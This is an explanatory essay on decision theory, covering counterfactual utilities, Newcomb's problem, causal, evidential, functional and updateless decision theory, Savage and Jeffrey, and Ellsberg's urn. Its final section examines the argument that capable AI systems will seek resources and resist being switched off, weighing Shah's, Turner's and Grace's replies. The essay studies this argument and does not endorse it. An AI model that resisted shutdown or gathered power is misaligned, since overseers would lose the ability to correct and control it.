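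Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that utilities that depend on what would have happened under another choice can lead to absurd decisions and violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In their example, someone has to play Russian roulette with either a gun that has a one-in-six chance of killing her or one that has a one-in-seven chance. She assigns a utility of 1 to surviving the one-in-six gun when the other would have killed her, 0.5 to surviving the one-in-seven gun when the other would have killed her, and 0 to everything else. If the two guns are independent, the expected utility is 5/6 × 1/7, or about 0.12, for the one-in-six gun and 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6, or about 0.07, for the one-in-seven gun. She therefore chooses the gun that is more likely to kill her.

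Koch and colleagues reply that a choice like the roulette player's can be reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. They imagine a judge who can release people before trial or require cash bail. About 83 per cent would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86 per cent under bail. On the same assumption of independence, bail prevents a rearrest in 14 per cent of cases but causes one in 12 per cent. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it may prefer release. This is a good defence of the judge, but the roulette player's choice is still just as absurd, and the axioms allow both.

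The paper's main result is that the original theorem still holds if an outcome consists of the decision and what would happen under every available decision. Violations appear only if we ignore what would have happened otherwise. Koch and colleagues illustrate this with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes.

| Lottery | Prizes | Chance of beating the next lottery |
|---|---|---|
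| a | 2, 4, 9 | 5/9 (against b) |
| b | 1, 6, 8 | 5/9 (against c) |
| c | 3, 5, 7 | 5/9 (against a) |

Someone who only wants to do better than the lottery she turned down will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Those preferences are circular if the outcomes are just prizes. The mathematical version of Maurice's defence is to include in the outcomes what the rejected lottery would have paid. Taking a instead of b is then a different prospect from taking a instead of c, so the preferences are no longer circular.

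It also has the same drawback, because the theorem requires the doctor to rank policies that nobody could follow, such as giving the drug to exactly those patients who would survive with it and die without it. Even for policies she could follow, the expected utility may depend on how many such patients there are, and trials cannot reveal this because each patient gets only one treatment. The expected utility can always be estimated from observable survival rates only if the utility is a sum with a separate term for the result of each possible decision. Koch and colleagues show which extra axiom leads to utilities of this form. With only two treatments, maximizing such a utility leads to the same choices as maximizing some ordinary utility function, so the choices can differ only when there are three or more treatments.

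To get back to ordinary utilities, Koch and colleagues add a stronger axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, which the four original axioms do not imply. Suppose two prospects involve the same decision for patients with the same characteristics, and have the same chances of each actual result. The axiom requires the doctor to be indifferent between them, whatever would have happened under other decisions. All five axioms hold if and only if her preferences maximize the expected value of a utility function that depends only on the decision, the patient's characteristics and the actual result.

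These utilities can still depend on the decision, so they can reflect the dealer's objection to lying. To make utility depend on results alone, we have to strengthen the axiom again, so that it requires a person to be indifferent between any two prospects with the same chances of each result, even if they involve different decisions. If the results are just "sale" and "no sale", the dealer satisfies the other four axioms but violates this one, because she prefers a guaranteed sale made honestly to a guaranteed sale made by lying.

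## Why the axioms do not choose between causal and evidential decision theory

The car dealer believes that she has a 30 per cent chance of a sale if she tells the truth. She can't have got that figure from the theorem, which covers preferences between lotteries. She chooses an act, so she needs another rule to work out which lottery each act gives her. Causal and evidential decision theory are the two main rules of this kind, and two people with the same preferences over lotteries can follow different ones.

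### Two meanings of "if"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose passing has a utility of 10, studying costs him 2, and his chance of passing is 90 per cent if he studies and 30 per cent if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3.

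For evidential decision theorists, "his chance of passing if he studies" is a conditional probability. It is the probability that he both studies and passes, divided by the probability that he studies, and it measures how confident he should be of passing if he learns that he is going to study. For causal decision theorists, it is the probability that he would pass if he were to study, given what studying can and can't influence. With A for an act, S for a state of the world and u(A, S) for the utility of doing A in S, the two rules are

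evidential: EU(A) = the sum over all S of P(S | A) × u(A, S)

causal: EU(A) = the sum over all S of P(S would be true if she did A) × u(A, S).

The two probabilities are usually the same, but they can differ because one event may be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, we have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

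Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula to David Lewis in a letter in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978. The formula has a technical problem with chance events, because there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Lewis avoids this problem by listing the hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on her act, and weighting each hypothesis by how likely she thinks it is before she acts.

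Under either rule, the weights for an act add up to one, so the act becomes an ordinary lottery and the theorem applies to it.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case where the rules disagree is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Someone may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Whichever choice she makes, there is a 99 per cent chance that he foresaw it.

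| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Eve follows the evidential rule and Carl follows the causal one. For both of them, utility rises in proportion to money. Eve calculates that

one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

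She takes one box. Carl reasons that his choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. If x is the probability that it is full, then

one box is worth x × $1,000,000,

both boxes are worth x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000 = x × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

He takes both, because they are worth $1,000 more whatever x is. He would do the same with any utility function that rises with money. Eve doesn't need an especially good predictor to take one box. If the predictor is right with probability p, one box is worth $1,000,000p to her and both are worth $1,000p + $1,001,000(1 − p), so she takes one box whenever p is above 0.5005.

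Eve and Carl agree about every lottery. Suppose Carl thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. We can print the four lotteries from their calculations on tickets and let a roulette wheel settle each one.

| Ticket | Expected value | Who thinks it describes which act |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing | $990,000 | Eve: one box |
| 50% chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 | $501,000 | Carl: both boxes |
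| 50% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing | $500,000 | Carl: one box |
| 1% chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 | $11,000 | Eve: both boxes |

Both of them rank the tickets in this order. They would also rank any other tickets the same way, because they have the same utility function and satisfy all four axioms. But they disagree about which ticket one gets by taking one box, and no axiom bears on that.

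*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, accordingly treats how to value a lottery and how to match lotteries to acts as separate questions. People who reject independence face the second question too. The cautious woman who squares her probabilities values Eve's lottery for taking one box at 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100 and the one for taking both at $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100. She takes one box if she follows the evidential rule, but both if she follows the causal rule, because taking both again comes out exactly $1,000 ahead.

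### Arguments about the boxes

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave much richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people. Anyone who takes one box could have had $1,000 more by taking both, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can also accept that it would be rational, before the prediction, to become the sort of person who takes one box, if one could, and still maintain that taking one box is a mistake when the time comes.

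The causal rule looks better in a medical version. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion that some people are born with causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Eighty per cent of smokers have the lesion, and 20 per cent of non-smokers do. Smoking has a utility of 1 and the lesion has a utility of −10. On the evidential rule, smoking is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining is worth −2, so a person should abstain. But abstaining doesn't protect her from the lesion or from cancer. On the causal rule, smoking is better by 1 whatever her chance of having the lesion.

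Ellery Eells defended the evidential rule against such examples in the early 1980s. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, someone who notices her craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so her chance of having the lesion is the same whether or not she smokes, and the evidential rule permits her to smoke. Eells thought the same reasoning led to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can know her own beliefs and desires, which cause both her choice and the prediction.

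Eells's defence works for people who know their own minds well. Lewis and others objected that a theory of rational choice should also apply to those who don't. The predictor may also know more about how Eve makes decisions than she does, in which case her choice still gives her evidence about his prediction.

Causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same act in most everyday decisions, so those decisions don't help settle the dispute. Paul Horwich argued in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that we cannot use intuitions about familiar decisions to choose between the two theories.

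### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Writers on game theory often say that rational players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by confessing. These are one suspect's utilities.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other suspect does. But the student used the same form of argument to conclude that he shouldn't study, and it failed because his chance of passing depended on whether he studied. The prisoner's argument therefore needs the premise that the other suspect's choice does not depend on hers in the relevant way.

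If q is the probability that the other suspect cooperates, and it is the same whatever she does, then cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. She should defect. Now suppose that the two suspects think so much alike that there is a 90 per cent chance they make the same choice. On the evidential rule,

cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7,

defecting is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3.

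Eve would cooperate here, as she would whenever the chance of a match was above two thirds. Carl would defect, because nothing he does affects the other suspect. Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, pointed out that each suspect in this version faces a Newcomb problem, with the other suspect's choice in place of the closed box.

If the suspects are strangers and neither one's choice is evidence about the other's, both rules recommend defecting. If they are psychological twins, defecting requires the further premise that only causal influence matters. The theorem doesn't establish that the choices are evidentially independent or that only causal influence matters, and it doesn't determine the utilities in the table. A suspect who cared about the other might assign mutual cooperation a utility of 5, and defecting would then no longer be better in both columns.

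### Functional and updateless decision theory

Some critics reject both rules. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem computes the same function, his prediction varies with the function's output, so the agent should take one box. In the smoking case, the lesion doesn't depend on the function, so she should smoke.

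Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Once in town, she knows she is safe. Paying would neither cause her rescue nor give her any more evidence of it, so she would keep her money if she followed either causal or evidential decision theory. A driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert. If she follows functional decision theory, she pays, so the driver rescues her.

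Causal decision theorists can reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that by the time the hitchhiker pays, paying can no longer benefit her. Functional decision theorists also have to explain which facts would be different if a function had a different output. This is fairly clear when the driver runs an exact simulation of the hitchhiker, but much less clear when he only judges people by their faces.

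Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent evaluates complete policies from the point of view she had before she observed anything, and follows the best one. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks her for $100. On heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once she has seen tails, paying only loses her $100, but she still pays because paying was the better policy before the toss.

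Yudkowsky and Soares also describe causal, evidential and functional decision theory as expected utility theories. A follower of any of them can satisfy the four axioms. Dai called his use of expected utility a temporary placeholder, so he did not regard it as the distinctive part of his theory.

### Whether von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the causal rule

Some readers think von Neumann and Morgenstern obviously had the causal rule in mind, which is a plausible guess about the two men. Economists normally evaluate a policy by its effects, and it would be surprising if the two founders of game theory had wanted people to choose acts for being evidence of good outcomes.

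But their book gives no direct evidence for it, because the two rules agree on its lotteries. When the shopper at the fruit stall picks a gamble, she neither changes the wheel nor learns anything about where it will stop. Her chance of an apple is 60 per cent whether we ask what her choice would cause or what it indicates. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had no reason to distinguish the two questions. Twenty-two years after their proof, Nozick published the puzzle that made the difference famous.

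The theorem does not depend on the causal rule, because every step of its proof holds for Eve. The proof ranks the outcomes, finds a matching gamble for each, and swaps outcomes for their matches. Eve can accept all of this while planning to take one box. The theorem is therefore compatible with taking one box or both.

### Where the probabilities come from

Someone who has chosen the causal or the evidential rule still needs probabilities to apply it. Most decisions, unlike bets on a roulette wheel, do not come with known odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply to that day. For this reason, the entry states that with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alone "we do not yet really have a decision theory".

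*On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts the theorem with an older result about betting that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The older result takes the value of money for granted and derives a person's probabilities from the bets she accepts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead took probabilities for granted and derived utilities from preferences. In 1954 Savage derived both from preferences.

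In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Suppose the mountaineer would rather win a prize if Saturday is clear than win the same prize if Sunday is clear. Savage takes this to mean that she thinks Saturday is more likely to be clear. This inference works only if her preference doesn't depend on the size of the prize and the prize is worth the same to her in any weather. Savage's axioms include both conditions. They also include the sure-thing principle, which is related to the independence axiom and says that the ranking of two acts can't depend on states in which they have the same outcome.

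We can turn her comparisons into numbers by using a coin that she regards as fair. If she would rather bet on a clear Saturday than on heads, her probability for a clear Saturday is above 0.5. If she would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on a clear Saturday, it is below 0.75. More tosses narrow the range further. One of Savage's axioms guarantees that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, so only one number fits all her comparisons. Once Savage had the probabilities, he could treat acts as lotteries and use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to obtain the utilities.

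Later versions of Savage's theorem require fewer impossible acts. Savage assumed that for each outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two such acts are enough to get essentially the same result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

### Choosing the states

Savage's formula weights each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and that probability is the same for every act. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "full" and "empty", this is Carl's calculation, so many people regard Savage as a causal decision theorist. But the problem can also be set out another way.

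| | The prediction is right (0.99) | The prediction is wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Savage's formula now gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, which are Eve's figures. The new states are probabilistically independent of her choice, because the prediction is 99 per cent likely to be right whatever she does. Carl objects that they still depend causally on her choice, because the predictor has already made his prediction and she makes it right or wrong by choosing one box or both.

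According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the states in an adequate decision table must be independent of the acts. But in Newcomb's problem, "independent" can mean two things. Using states that the act can't influence leads to the causal answer, while using states that the act gives no evidence about leads to the evidential one. Savage described states as things outside the agent's control, which favours the causal answer. But none of his axioms mentions control, and a person's preferences can satisfy them on either table.

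The choice of states also affects what the axioms require. Suppose a smoker treats "long life" and "short life" as the states. Smoking is more pleasant in both, so it has the higher expected utility under Savage's formula, even if smoking shortens lives. To avoid this result, we must use states that describe how the smoker's body would respond to tobacco. Whoever chooses the states therefore has to know whether the smoker thinks lifespan depends on smoking, although Savage meant to work out people's beliefs from their preferences.

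### Jeffrey, Bolker and Joyce

Jeffrey's theory has no such restriction, because it ranks acts as well as states and outcomes as propositions, and gives each a probability. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. Jeffrey thought of this as news value. If Eve takes one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.99 and otherwise empty, so for her the desirability of "I take one box" is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

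Jeffrey's formula is thus the evidential calculation. But Bolker's representation theorem for it is about how people rank propositions, and concluding that they should perform whichever act would be the best news requires another premise. Carl can agree that he would be delighted to learn that he was about to take one box, and still take both.

Someone hoping for a dry picnic shows why Bolker's theorem can leave the probabilities unsettled. These two descriptions of her fit the same preferences.

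| | Probability, first description | Desirability, first description | Probability, second description | Desirability, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Rain | 0.4 | −15 | 0.6 | −10 |

She expects a dry day on the first description and rain on the second. The average desirability is zero in both. To get the second from the first, we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 − d/30, where d is the proposition's desirability, and divide d by the same factor. This doesn't change the order of desirability, so we can't tell from her preferences which description is correct.

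The method works only if every desirability is below 30, since otherwise some probability would be zero or negative. If there is no limit to how good or bad a proposition can be, every adjustment of this kind has that problem, so the probabilities are unique.

In 1999 James Joyce proposed a different remedy, which adds a person's judgements about which propositions are more likely, with their own axioms, instead of deriving them from her preferences. If the picnicker tells us that she thinks a dry day is more likely than rain, we can reject the second description, and enough judgements of this kind leave only one set of probabilities. Joyce also proved a general theorem that covers both decision theories, using a formula that contains a probability on the supposition that the agent performs an act. The result is evidential decision theory if we interpret the supposition as learning that she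 performs the act, and causal decision theory if we interpret it as what would happen if she did. Brad Armendt had already published a theorem specifically for the causal theory in the 1980s.

| Theorem | What goes in | What comes out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with given probabilities | Utilities | The zero and unit of utility |
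| Savage | Preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states | Probabilities and utilities | The zero and unit of utility |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions the agent thinks possible | Probabilities and desirabilities | Often the probabilities too |
| Joyce | Preferences over propositions, and judgements of which are more likely | Probabilities and utilities | The zero and unit of utility, and whether to suppose acts causally or evidentially |

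### Probabilities for one's own acts

The LessWrong essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework suits an agent who sees herself as part of the physical world. Such an agent needs a framework that lets her represent everything she can think about, including her own choices (richness), and doesn't make her rank anything she considers impossible (austerity). Savage's framework fails the first requirement because it assigns no probability to "I take one box", and the second because it makes her rank acts such as one that starts a nuclear war if and only if it rains.

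*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes a framework for describing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing acts. Jeffrey's own rule was evidential, but the paper notes that one can also state a causal rule within his framework. Accepting the paper's argument therefore doesn't commit anyone to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected one part of what they call richness. He held that someone who is still deliberating can't have a probability for what she will choose. If he is right, the evidential rule can't be applied, since calculating P(S | A) requires dividing by the probability of A. Joyce replied that people can sensibly have such probabilities, although we can't measure them with bets, because a large bet that Eve will take one box would give her a new reason to do so. The causal rule permits these probabilities but doesn't need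 them.

Austerity also has a drawback. If Eve becomes certain that she will take one box, taking both has probability zero and drops out of her ranking, so she can no longer say that it would have been worse. Herrmann and his co-authors consider this an advantage. They think the useful part of saying "I should have chosen the other room" is usually a lesson about similar choices in future. That is a reasonable account of regret after a repeated choice, but it fits Newcomb's problem poorly because Carl's argument is about what Eve could have had on this one occasion.

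### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which sensible people seem to have no definite probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

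Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they assigned probabilities to the colours, the first preference would mean that they considered red more likely than black. The second would mean that they considered black or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore black more likely than red, so no set of probabilities fits both preferences. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs differ only in the prize for yellow, which is the same for both options within each pair.

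These preferences do not violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, although the table looks like Allais's. Bet I is a lottery with a one-in-three chance of $100, and bet IV is a lottery with a two-in-three chance. Nobody has given the probabilities for bets II and III, so they are not lotteries and the axioms do not apply to them.

Someone will make Ellsberg's choices if they value each bet by its lowest expected utility over all the possible mixtures of balls. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule of this kind in 1989. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, bet I is worth 1/3. Bet II is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. Bet III is worth 1/3, since there may be no yellow ones, and bet IV is worth 2/3. When the odds are known, there is only one mixture to consider, so the rule reduces to expected utility, and someone who follows it satisfies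 all four axioms for every lottery.

We could extend the theorem by measuring unknown probabilities against known ones, but this works only for people who satisfy some further axiom, such as the sure-thing principle. If a person is indifferent between a bet on black and a wheel with a 25 per cent chance of the same prize, we could say that her probability for black is 25 per cent. For the person who considers the worst mixture, this method gives 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "black or yellow", when the first two should add up to the third.

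### Learning something new

The theorem also has no rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Suppose the mountaineer thinks a clear Saturday is 50 per cent likely. The forecaster predicts clear weather before 80 per cent of clear days and 20 per cent of other days, and he has just predicted it for Saturday. The standard rule, conditionalization, is to adopt the probability she previously assigned to a clear day given such a forecast, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 per cent.

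If she ignores the forecast and sticks to 50 per cent, she violates none of the four axioms. The forecast should change her view of which lottery she gets by climbing, but her preferences between lotteries with known odds can stay the same.

I. J. Good's 1967 proof that expected utility maximizers have no reason to refuse free information assumes that they will conditionalize on what they learn and that their choices are not evidence about the state of the world. Eve violates the second assumption.

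Suppose someone offers to open the closed box before Eve chooses. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because once she knows what is in the closed box, taking the open one adds $1,000. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, so by her calculation looking is worth $11,000 and not looking is worth $990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. Carl would pay nothing, because he will take both boxes either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. An evidential decision theorist can answer that the people who leave with a million dollars are usually those who refuse to look.

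## Whether coherent preferences imply goal-directed behaviour

Eve and Carl disagree about the boxes, but both are trying to end up with as much money as they can. Many people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence expect that very capable machines will also try hard to achieve some aim in the world. They often argue for this starting from the axioms.

The argument has three steps.

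1. A very capable agent will not accept avoidable losses, so it must maximize expected utility. This is the coherence argument that Thornley criticized.
2. An agent that maximizes expected utility has a goal and steers the world towards it.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and more time. The agent will therefore gather resources and resist being switched off.

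Suppose for now that the first step is sound. The second step must still show that a fact about preferences implies goal-directed behaviour, which is behaviour that reliably steers the world towards certain future states across varied circumstances. A chess program that can force checkmate from thousands of positions is goal-directed in this sense, but a boulder that rolls to the bottom of a hill is not, because a ditch halfway down would stop it.

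### A robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected the second step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It has no aim that we could frustrate by moving or unplugging it, yet it perfectly maximizes some utility function.

The utility function is defined over histories, which are full sequences of observations and actions. A policy gives an action for every history so far, and this robot's policy is always to twitch. Shah gives the robot a utility of 1 for each step at which it follows its policy and 0 for every other step. Over three steps, twitching every time scores 3 and lying still once scores 2. The robot always twitches, so it gets the highest possible score. Any other machine would too, because we can write its function after seeing what it does.

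This version fails if the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose the robot is on a high shelf, and its first twitch will make it fall and break. If it lay still for one step, someone would move it to the floor, where it could twitch nine times before its battery ran out. Twitching at once scores 1 and waiting scores 9, so a maximizer would wait, but the robot twitches at once.

A researcher who had used a similar construction in an earlier paper suggested the correction. Once the robot departs from its policy, it scores 0 at that step and every later one.

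| | Shah's version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch at once and break | 1 | 1 |
| Lie still once, then twitch nine times | 9 | 0 |

Shah accepted the point and explained that he had assumed the robot runs forever, in which case both versions work. We can make the function simpler by giving a whole history a utility of 1 if the robot never departs from its policy and 0 if it ever does. The robot's expected utility is then 1, the maximum possible, even when chance affects what happens to it. If we rank all lotteries over histories by this function, the ranking satisfies all four axioms.

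A clever machine that tries to twitch as much as possible would protect itself so that it could keep twitching, and one reader objected that a twitching robot might be dangerous for this reason. But Shah's robot could just be a random number generator wired to some motors. The simple utility function gives breaking after one twitch the same value as twitching for a million years, so protecting itself would not increase the robot's utility.

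One could also object that such a robot is too stupid to matter. Shah replies that a machine might contain a very accurate model of the world that has no influence on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build this machine, but the axioms do not rule it out.

Shah also considers a world without chance. A machine that could predict everything exactly would never face a real gamble, so the axioms would require little more than that its preferences be complete and transitive. Most people who worry about AI think the danger would be just as great in that world, but it is hard to believe that a machine would take over merely because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

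Another common argument is that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a disaster. Shah counters with a utility function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others. If the designer mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The argument works when the mistake concerns a broad goal, such as making people's lives go well, so it assumes that the machine has a goal of that kind.

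### States of the world and histories

Shah's function can reward a twitch because histories include actions. The theorem also allows utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, with no record of what the agent did, but this restriction is an extra assumption. It rules out some behaviour. For example, a robot might keep moving a cup from a table to a shelf and back, running down its battery. If it would always rather have more charge, no utility function over states fits its behaviour, because each round trip leaves the cup where it was and the battery lower.

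The twitching robot passes even this test if its twitches don't affect which states it reaches, because every utility function over states then fits its behaviour. A machine that is indifferent between all states also passes, whatever it does.

The restriction also excludes some sensible aims. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. Her aim is spread over time, so a snapshot of the world at one moment can't contain it. Ngo added that real agents never return to exactly the same state. A traveller who makes a circular trip comes back a little older and with new memories.

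Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, suggested defining outcomes more finely than states but more coarsely than histories. He would count two histories as the same outcome if the difference between them is unlikely to matter to any process that selects or improves agents. Whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another is unlikely to matter to any such process in our world, so both patterns lead to the same outcome and no utility function can rank one above the other. This gives some content to the claim that a machine maximizes expected utility, but the content comes from facts about which differences matter to programmers, markets and natural selection, and we have to find those out separately.

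We can also give the claim content by learning more about what the machine would choose. Shah conceded to a critic that expected utility maximization is not an empty description if we know how an agent would behave in situations that never arise. We need to know its choices between gambles whose results we describe in the same way each time. Its policy is not enough, because Shah's construction works even for a complete policy. Suppose a designer makes three copies of a delivery robot and offers each a different pair of routes. If one copy takes the coast road over the motorway, another the motorway over the hill road, and the third the hill road over the coast road, no utility function over routes fits the robot. This result requires that the designer not treat "the coast road when the motorway was available" as a separate outcome, for the reason given in the discussion of Maurice's holidays.

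### How many rankings favour keeping options open

In August 2021 Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, used the difference between states and histories to work out when satisfying the axioms is evidence about an agent's behaviour. He asked what happens if we keep the agent's utility numbers but shuffle which outcome gets which number. Each shuffle produces another set of preferences that satisfies the axioms. If most of these sets favour the same act, learning that an agent satisfies the axioms gives us some evidence that it will perform that act.

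For example, a robot chooses twice between pressing a left button and a right button. If it presses left first, it enters room A and the door locks, so the second press has no effect. If it presses right first, it reaches a corridor, and the second press takes it to room B or room C.

Suppose the robot cares only about which room it ends up in. Three rooms can be ranked in six ways, and in four of them the best room is B or C. Pressing right, which keeps a choice open, is therefore the better move for two thirds of the possible rankings.

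Now suppose the robot cares about the whole history, including its own presses. There are four histories: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and the best history begins with left in 12 of those and with right in the other 12. Knowing that the robot satisfies the axioms therefore gives us no reason to expect it to press one button first rather than the other.

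Turner's theorems generalize the first case. In the settings they cover, most preferences over states favour staying alive and keeping options open, so satisfying the axioms is evidence of some goal-directedness. For preferences over full histories of actions and observations, he found no such tendency and concluded that we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it satisfies the axioms.

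The number of rankings that favour an outcome does not show how likely engineers are to build a machine that prefers it. A designer who wants the robot in room A will give it a goal that room A satisfies, however many other goals favour the corridor. Turner acknowledged the possible objection that people do not choose machines' rewards at random, but thought one could still learn a good deal from the count about the pressures on an optimizing agent.

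### What it takes to get a sum of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, a program learns to collect as much reward, a numerical signal, as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected total of such a signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true.

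If an agent's preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. We could then define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened, so an agent might need a perfect memory to calculate it. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on the latest observation and action.

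To get rewards of that kind, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and put the same step in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step added. The five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

u(step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h),

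where r is the reward for the step, h is the rest of the history, and a history with no steps has a utility of 0.

If γ is always 1, the agent can't care which of two histories a delay comes before. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone goes to a concert or has dinner at home, and she must queue for an hour before one of them. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between queuing only if the coin picks the concert and queuing only if it picks dinner, even if she likes concerts much more. Many people would prefer one to the other, so this is a substantial restriction.

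The fifth axiom excludes some of the utility functions that Shah's construction produces. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch left and then right. As a first step, left has a utility of 1 and right has 0. But left followed by right has a utility of 1, and left followed by left has 0. Putting a left twitch in front therefore multiplies the difference in utility between left and right by −1, which the axiom does not allow.

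The five axioms do not exclude a robot that always makes the same twitch. We can give it a reward of 0 for every twitch and −1 for anything else, with γ equal to 1. Its total reward is then always 0, the highest possible. An agent can therefore satisfy all five axioms, and so maximize a sum of rewards, without steering the world towards anything.

### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that a twitching creature could be maximizing some utility function. She objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may make some kinds much more common.

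She also distinguishes how an agent looks from the outside from what happens inside it. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. An observer sees two stationary cars but has reason to expect the couples to behave differently later. Similarly, an outsider might invent a utility function that fits a twitching creature, but if the creature has its own preferences and the twitching frustrates them, it has a reason to change.

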